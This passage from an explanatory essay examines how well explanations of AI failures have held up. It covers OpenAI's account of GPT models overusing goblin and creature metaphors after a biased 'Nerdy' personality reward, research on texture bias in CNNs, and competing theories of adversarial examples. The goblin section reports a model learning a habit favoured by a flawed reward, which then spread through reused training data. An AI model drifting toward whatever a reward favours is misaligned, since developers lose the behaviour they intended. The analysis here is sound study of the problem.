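A year later OpenAI published a fuller investigation of a less serious problem, in which its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. On 28 April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an instruction that OpenAI had given GPT-5.5 for use in Codex, the company's programming tool, never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that anyone could read the instruction in a file OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

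Outsiders confirmed the habit and started guessing at the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected some of their theories. One was that models that try too hard to write well without understanding good writing fixate on a few tricks, and that goblins are an evocative one. Arena, a site where people compare AI models, plotted the use of creature words across successive GPT models. The plot showed GPT-5.5's behavior without any instruction to avoid such words.

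OpenAI published its own account, *Where the goblins came from*, on 29 April 2026. The company had first seen the pattern in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and staff checked it for verbal tics. After that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI traced the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

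The first clue was where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Dividing one by the other shows how over-represented the goblins were:

$$\frac{66.7}{2.5} \approx 26.7.$$

Nerdy therefore had nearly 27 times its proportional share. The contrast with everything else is starker, because the other 97.5% of responses contained only 33.3% of the mentions:

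$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

Responses under Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This is only a correlation. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the Nerdy instructions might have led the model to mention goblins without any fault in training.

OpenAI next examined the rewards by comparing answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. Comparing answers within a task removes differences in what people ask about. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI did not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the reward favoured neither kind of answer and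 the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour creatures by chance about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI did not report how large the bonus for goblins was.

The biased reward explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI had applied that reward only when those instructions were present. To see whether the habit had spread, the company tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instructions was much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, but a second cause acting on both conditions could produce the same pattern.

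The company also proposed a feedback loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them learns the habit by imitation, even if it is no longer rewarded. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

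Later events fit this account. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI used the instruction in Codex as a stopgap and intended to fix the problem by removing the biased reward and filtering creature words out of the training data.

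A model trained after those changes should mention goblins less often, and outsiders can check this by counting the mentions. But a drop would not by itself show that OpenAI's explanation is right, because filtering out the creature words should reduce the mentions however goblins got into the data. A better test would be to train two models on unfiltered data, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it, and compare how often they mention goblins in ordinary conversations.

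### What outsiders could check

| Failure | Data that settled the main question | Who held them | What outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive text | The training method for text-davinci-002 | OpenAI, until it published the index | The behaviour of both models while they were available |
| Flattery | The contents of the update, its rewards and its test results | OpenAI | The flattery itself, for a few days |
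| Goblins | Use by personality, reward scores and fine-tuning data | OpenAI | How often models mention creatures, and the effect of the Codex instruction |

OpenAI had access to the relevant data in all three cases, but its priorities determined how soon it published an explanation. The flattery reached a service with 500 million weekly users and became a major news story, and the company published a detailed account eight days after the release began. The goblins seemed harmless, so more than five months passed between the first sighting and the published explanation. OpenAI had nothing to investigate in the case of text-davinci-002, since it had known all along how it trained the model.

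Outsiders could check more of the goblin account than of the others. Arena's plot is independent evidence of the behaviour, and OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the line about goblins, so users could see what the instruction was suppressing. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on the percentages about Nerdy, the reward comparison and the search of the fine-tuning data. These findings support one another, which makes them somewhat more credible, but they all come from a single investigation by OpenAI of its own product.

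An explanation's survival is stronger evidence for it when other researchers could have refuted it. Land and Bartolo could have refuted the explanation of glitch tokens, so its survival counts in its favour. OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and the goblins might last just as long simply because nobody else can rerun the analysis unless the company gives outside assessors the records.

Researchers can still test the general mechanisms on open-weight models. They could reward creature words under one set of instructions, fine-tune a second model on the first one's answers, and see whether the creature words spread. If they did, the proposed loop would be more credible, but the experiment could not establish that the same loop operated in GPT-5.5. Similarly, the work on Olmo 3 cannot establish what happened in text-davinci-002.

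## Texture bias in image classifiers: an accepted explanation challenged after seven years

Image classifiers are programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers could download well-known classifiers, retrain them and repeat each other's experiments. Even so, an explanation from 2018 went about seven years without a major challenge.

Most of these classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers. Developers usually trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks did about as well as people on ordinary photographs but much worse on altered ones, such as silhouettes, outline drawings and noisy images.

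Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that the networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, whereas people rely on shape. Many researchers had assumed that CNNs also used shape, combining edges into wheels and wheels into cars. A reliance on texture would explain why the networks fail on silhouettes, which have no texture. But silhouettes also look very different from the ImageNet photographs the networks were trained on, and that difference alone might have caused the failures.

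### The cat with elephant skin

To get around this problem, Geirhos and colleagues made images that looked more natural but contained contradictory cues. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another, to combine pictures of objects with pictures of textures. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave it a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

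The full set had 1,280 images in 16 categories. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9%, while the four CNNs scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. The researchers told another group of people to ignore shape and choose the texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias.

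The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the category. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. This intervention test is good evidence that training data affect the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet, rather than the design of CNNs, had caused that preference.

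The evidence that the preference for texture causes the failures on altered images was weaker. On a benchmark of 15 corruptions, such as fog, noise and blur, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. Training on both ordinary and stylised images reduced this to 69.3. But the network trained only on stylised images scored 77.3, despite its shape bias of 81%. It performed better on noise and worse on blur, so a stronger shape bias did not bring a general improvement.

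### How the claim became a premise

The following year, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) started from the original result and asked where the bias came from. As of March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked the study by Geirhos and colleagues as the eighth most influential paper from the 2019 conference where it appeared, though such rankings are rough.

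Developers began to report shape bias as a mark of quality. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a record 87%. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) later reported 99% for Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) used the score as one of several routine comparisons between models. Geirhos also helped extend the test to language models that can read images. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), these models scored 53–74% on multiple-choice questions, and changing the prompt could move one model's score between 49% and 72%.

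Other researchers used texture to explain mistakes on unaltered photographs. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) studied photographs that classifiers confidently get wrong, and reported that over 90% contained a texture not typical of the true category. However, they identified each texture by comparing the classifier's output for the photograph with its outputs for pure textures. If a classifier mistakes a picture for a honeycomb, this method will tend to find a honeycomb-like texture whatever caused the mistake. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence that texture caused the mistakes.

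### Early qualifications

Hermann and colleagues showed how much texture bias depends on training choices. Developers often train a network on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the original photograph. A small crop of a dog may show plenty of fur but no outline. Larger crops, longer training, and added blur, noise and colour distortion together raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, but lowered its ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

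They also found that the original network retained a lot of information about shape that its final answers did not reflect. A simple classifier using ResNet-50's internal activity could identify the shape in a conflict image 66% of the time and the texture 81% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

The shape bias score leaves out images where the model's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. Before the changes in training, Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 matched the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%, so its shape bias of 19.5% ignores the other 40%. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) noted this limitation after getting conflicting results. Vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly, had a higher shape bias than ResNet, but ResNet's full pattern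 of errors was more like people's.

Style transfer also spreads texture over the background. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually replaced the background with white. They also measured preference differently, by checking whether a network represented an image as more similar to one with the same shape or to one with the same texture. ResNet-50 matched the original images by shape only 2% of the time, but did so slightly more than half the time when the background was white. Several other models matched by shape 70–80% of the time.

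An untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape on this test, perhaps because matching shapes overlapped in position. When the researchers moved the shapes to random positions, all the models still chose shape more often than chance. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias with textured silhouettes on a white background, but they reported it in an appendix and considered those images harder to interpret.

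### Why a conflict does not measure reliance

The major challenge came from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the supposed textures also contained colour and fragments of shape, and that texture covered the whole image while the shape occupied only part of it. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

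Their more basic objection was that a forced choice shows only which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. In an ordinary photograph the cues indicate the same class, and the network may depend heavily on a cue that it would not follow in a conflict.

A hypothetical classifier shows how this can happen. It answers by texture when the texture is clear, and by shape otherwise. Of 100 ordinary photographs, 30 have both a clear texture and a clear shape, 60 have only a clear shape, and 10 have only a clear texture. The classifier gets all 100 right. In conflict images the texture is always clear, so it always answers by texture and has a shape bias of 0%. Yet it relies more on shape to classify the ordinary photographs, where removing texture causes 10 errors and removing shape causes 60.

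### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers rely on each cue by suppressing it and recording how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts such as a paw or a wheel. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

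They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories as the original study. People chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same person's or network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
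| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained on captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The fine shuffle reduced accuracy the most for both people and models, and the basic ResNet-50 lost far more than people did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this dependence. Across ImageNet, classification also depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 categories. Exceptions included zebras, corn and spiders' webs.

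The fine shuffle may exaggerate the dependence, because it adds artificial lines where the tiles meet. As a control, the researchers drew such lines on unshuffled images. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with the shuffle. Shuffling therefore caused much of the drop in score, but the lines also caused a lot of it. Some modern training methods blank out patches of an image, which may have prepared networks for this kind of disruption.

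The results also conflict less with the original claim than the two papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with *global* shape, and the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from smoothing texture than from the coarse shuffle. Their definition of texture also included small shapes, so a picture crowded with bottles counted as a bottle texture. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape could therefore count as texture under that definition.

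The project began as an attempt to compare models for everyday photographs with models for satellite images, according to BIFOLD's *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from the researchers' institute in Berlin. Cue-conflict images were no use for this, since they work only for objects with distinct outlines. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on five medical and five satellite datasets. Because the number of categories varied, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and normal performance as 1:

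$$\frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing texture substantially reduced performance on all the satellite datasets, where fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns. Networks of the same design therefore relied on different cues depending on what they were classifying.

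### New tests in 2026

The main follow-ups came from other research groups. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling might damage images more than smoothing does. Suppose that removing shape in the invented example had also ruined half of the 40 clear textures. The classifier would then have got 20 photographs right instead of 40, and we would wrongly have blamed the whole loss on the removal of shape.

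Jiang and colleagues estimated damage from simple image measurements that do not depend on the networks under test. They calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and defined the damage as

$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

When they compared images with similar damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suppresses texture, than from warping, which disrupts shape. Burgert and colleagues had found the opposite.

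But Jiang and colleagues had also replaced shuffling with warping. In a preliminary test at fixed settings, before they matched the damage, four of the five CNNs already lost more from blurring than from warping. The change of method may therefore explain the opposite result just as well as the matching does. Blurring also softens outlines, so some of the loss they attributed to texture may have come from shape. A more decisive test would suppress each cue in several ways on the same networks, with and without matching.

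Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the original images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Part of the human preference for shape may therefore reflect how hard the textures were to recognise.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark with clearer cues. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the original images. They chose half of the categories for their distinctive shapes and half for their distinctive textures, which partly explains the even score. The difference between the two scores shows that the measured preference depends heavily on the images, but it doesn't show which cue matters more in a typical photograph.

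### What was overturned

The original measurement still holds, since studies both by Hermann and colleagues and by Tartaglini and colleagues found a strong texture preference on the original images. The later work shows that this preference is specific to images in which texture is unusually prominent.

The claim that CNNs are texture-biased by nature is wrong, but Geirhos and colleagues had themselves rejected it when they attributed the bias to ImageNet. The claim seems to have spread as others repeated their finding without that qualification. The experiments on training choices had already undermined it by 2019, and the medical and satellite results are further evidence against it.

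Researchers now dispute whether CNNs rely on texture more than shape to recognise ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that they do, but Jiang and colleagues' results show that the answer can change with the method of suppression. The explanation has therefore narrowed, and what remains is contested, but it has not yet been overturned.

Researchers have not settled on a new standard either. In September 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* presented another method for reducing texture bias and tested it on cue-conflict images. That month, *The Shape of Events* reported both cue-conflict scores and results from tests with shuffled tiles.

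## Adversarial examples: more than a decade without a settled cause

The texture explanation went about seven years without a major challenge. No explanation of adversarial examples, another failure of image classifiers, has been accepted for that long. An adversarial example is a photograph whose pixels have been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network that recognised the original give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the problem since 2013, using public datasets and networks that anyone can train, and they still disagree about its cause.

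### Rare pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that for every image they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network misclassified. The harmful changes are very specific, since random noise did far less damage. Even when they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right.

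They also found that adversarial examples transfer, which means that an image altered to fool one network often fools another. They split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained networks on each, so networks from different halves had no training images in common. Images altered to fool a network trained on one half produced an error rate of 5.9% in a network trained on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the alterations, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

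Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the space of possible images. The pockets would be so rare that ordinary test images almost never fall into one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. Similarly, a number picked at random is almost never rational but always has rational numbers very close to it.

Tanay and Griffin pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the analogy does not explain why training would create such pockets. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that deep networks are so non-linear that their output can change abruptly. But in their own tests, one of the linear classifiers, which only add up weighted pixel values, was about as easy to fool as the deep networks.

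### Too much linearity

A year later, two of the original researchers, Goodfellow and Szegedy, joined Shlens in proposing the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014).

A linear classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose someone changes every input by a small amount $e$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change then raises the score by $e\,|w_i|$. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, the total shift is

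$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e\,|w_i| = e\,m\,n.$$

The change to each input stays tiny, but the shift grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. If the average weight is 0.01, changing every input by one step shifts the score by

$$\frac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9.$$

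In a standard two-way classifier, this shift is enough to turn 95% confidence in one answer into 95% confidence in the other. If the changes went up or down at random, most would cancel out, and the typical shift would be about $e\,m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. This explains why noise is much less harmful than a deliberate change of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, which left the digits readable. Deep networks are not linear overall, but developers often build them from components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. When the researchers calculated the changes as if a deep network were linear, it misclassified 89.4% of digits.

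The researchers also changed an image by increasing amounts in one direction. The wrong answers covered a wide, continuous range, which is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. To explain transfer, they proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a linear classifier both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear type of network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

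In 2016, Tanay and Griffin described the linear explanation as generally accepted. If they were right, researchers had agreed on a cause within three years of the first report. But they were proposing a rival explanation, which gave them a reason to emphasize how widely accepted the existing one was.

Whatever agreement there was did not last. A common type of network consists of many linear pieces joined at kinks, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found many pieces between them, more than there were in a random direction. That refutes the strict assumption, though the network could still be close to linear overall if the kinks are slight. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) added in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less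 linear classifiers had not proved more robust to adversarial changes.

The derivation also leaves out the score of the unaltered image, which is a sum over the same $n$ inputs and so may grow with $n$ too. A shift of 5.9 matters only if the original score is not much larger. The arithmetic shows how tiny changes can add up, but not why trained networks have so little margin against them.

### High dimensions and limited data

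Some theorists argued that the lack of margin is unavoidable. They proved that if data follow certain distributions in a high-dimensional space, any boundary between two classes passes close to most of the points, so no classifier could withstand small changes. Ilyas and colleagues objected that this cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets.

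*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that real images violate the assumptions of these proofs, since each class occupies too small a region. But on datasets designed to isolate the effect of resolution, as resolution rose from 64 to 400, the average squared change needed to fool a classifier fell about 15-fold on one dataset and more than fivefold on another. The proofs therefore do not show that the failure is inevitable for photographs, but the intuition behind them, that higher dimension makes classifiers easier to fool, seems partly right.

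In other explanations, the cause lies in the training data. In one theoretical model, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Tanay and Griffin's own proposal, boundary tilting, also involves overfitting, or learning chance patterns in the training set. Training only requires the boundary to separate the images the network has seen. Beyond those images, the boundary can tilt at almost any angle, and it may end up very close to them.

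Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the newest geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. Each small image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of one class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions, but the set that an ordinary network classifies as "cat" extends along about 3,060. Almost all the images in that set look like noise to people. Because the set extends along nearly every dimension, it will be close to any image, including every photograph of a dog.

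If this theory is right, networks with smaller sets should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 networks, though even the most robust ones had sets of about 250 dimensions. This supports the theory, but it is still a correlation. Developers had trained the robust networks to resist adversarial examples, and that training could have shrunk the sets as a side effect.

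### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit patterns that are useful for classifying images but that people cannot see. They call such a pattern a non-robust feature. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ assigns a number to each image $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that

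$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

A feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst possible small change to each image. A dog's ears are robust because slight changes to the pixels cannot remove them. A faint pattern common in photographs of dogs could be just as useful, but a tiny change can erase it or replace it with the pattern for cats. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ears over the faint pattern.

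To test this, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole dataset, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels. In one version of the training set they chose the wrong labels at random, and in another they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label.

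| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with false labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule's result is more convincing because everything visible in those images would teach a network the wrong answer. A network that learned to call visible dogs cats would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. To reach 43.7%, the trained network must have learned something from the imperceptible alterations that also holds for real cats. This is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples are only accidents of one network's training.

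In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way became fairly robust. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had almost no robustness. The training method was the same in both cases, so the data affect robustness.

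The theory also accounts for transfer, because networks trained on similar data should pick up similar patterns. The researchers trained five network designs on the images with fixed false labels. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Bugs as well as features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of responses. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations can contain faint traces of visible features. These traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the experiment with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the version with a fixed rule avoids this problem because its visible features count against the right answer.

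Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the result was a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test. Engstrom and colleagues thought the same process explained both experiments. If a model labels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a second model can learn that association from the label.

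The most important response was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran looked for alterations that fooled one network while ten others still classified the image correctly. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual kind. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with a fixed rule for false labels. A network trained on the usual kind of adversarial example classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, while one trained on the new kind classified only 2.5% correctly. The second network had learned to match what was visible in the images to the false labels, so these adversarial examples contained nothing useful about the classes.

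Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. Each image was all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large changes to the images. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network until it had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after a single pass through the data produced a robust network, so overfitting caused the vulnerability in this task.

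Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still use fragile but predictive patterns. They wrote that they had never meant to rule out adversarial examples that are bugs, or to claim that the dataset was the only cause. The two sides therefore agreed on the experimental results and agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

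Researchers disagreed on definitions. Nakkiran considered the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because under it every dataset has such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned whether these features are really useful, since researchers had extracted them from only one family of models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) introduced a measure for separating bugs from adversarial examples that use non-robust features. Seven years after the exchange, researchers were still working out how much of the problem each kind accounts for.

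### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store information. A network often represents a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It can store more features than that space has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, but then the directions cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

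$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from other features, and it is usually small because few features are active at once. But suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap with "has fur" by 0.05, and someone alters an image so that each activates at a strength of 0.1. Together they add $200 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the reading, as much as actual fur would.

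*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and varied how rarely each feature occurred. Rare features seldom interfere with one another, so networks put more of them in superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition, though it dipped when features settled into opposite pairs.

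Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse, whether making a network more robust reduces its superposition. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with correct labels, made the small networks more robust and reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only this direction, because nobody had a way to control superposition in a full-sized network. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used a tool that tries to decompose a network's activity into separate features. The tool worked better on the more robust versions, which suggests that robust training reduces superposition in real networks, but not that superposition had made them vulnerable.

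Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) went further in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in 2025 and since revised. They used an artificial task in which each input counts as evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them calculate the correct answer after any change to the inputs, which is impossible with photographs. When the network's narrowest layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. As they packed more classes into the same number of dimensions, robustness fell steadily.

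The same experiments give the most detailed account of transfer. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of adversarial examples transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The researchers could also predict the alterations from the overlaps between features. Their predictions scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random directions give.

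The results for image classifiers are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final answer and measured how well overlaps between classes predicted an alteration's effect on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Some networks without the added layer also had high correlations, but only under strong weight decay, which compressed their internal activity. Superposition may explain a lot in tightly compressed networks and much less elsewhere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

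### Different questions

Many of these theories can be true together because they explain partly different things: why adversarial examples exist, why they transfer, and why one particular change works when most others of the same size do not.

| Explanation | Why they exist | Why they transfer | Why a particular change works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | Rare regions lie near every image | No clear answer | It happens to reach a pocket |
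| Linearity | Many tiny changes add up | Networks learn similar weights | It follows the signs of the weights |
| High dimensions | Most images lie near a boundary | No clear answer | It crosses the nearest boundary |
| Limited data | The network overfits | No clear answer | It exploits an accident of training |
| Non-robust features | Networks use fragile patterns | Networks learn the same patterns | It adds another class's pattern |
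| Superposition | Stored features interfere | Similar data produce similar arrangements | It follows the overlaps between features |

Linearity and superposition are especially compatible. Both involve many small effects adding up, and superposition could explain why a network is sensitive in some directions and not in others. Ilyas and colleagues also regard the need for more data as a consequence of their own theory, because a network that has to ignore fragile patterns has less information to learn from in each image. Evidence for one of these accounts is therefore not necessarily evidence against another.

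Some claims do conflict. Adversarial examples cannot occupy only isolated pockets if they also cover the wide regions that Goodfellow and colleagues found. Researchers also disagree about whether fragility is a property of the data or of the network. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a pattern's fragility to the images themselves. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it. In principle, researchers could settle this by changing how a full-sized classifier stores its features while keeping the data the same, but they would need the control over superposition that Gorton and Lewis lacked.

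### Agreement on how to test

Researchers agree much more about how to measure the failure than about its cause. They set a limit on changes to an image and define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within that limit. For CIFAR-10, the most common limit is 8/255 per pixel value.

Nobody can try every possible change to an image, so researchers run a standard set of automated tests and count an image as safe if none of them fools the network. The share of safe images is the network's robust accuracy, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by it. Salvatore and colleagues explain that this score is an upper bound, because a stronger test might succeed where these failed. In their study, one ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%, while one of the more robust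 networks had a robust accuracy of 71.07%.

This measure covers only small changes of one kind, which Engstrom and colleagues agreed in 2019 are a tiny subset of the changes a network should withstand. But it gives researchers a common way to compare defences without agreeing on a cause. Adversarial training improves the score whether the vulnerability comes from fragile patterns, interference or both.

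### Why open access has not been enough

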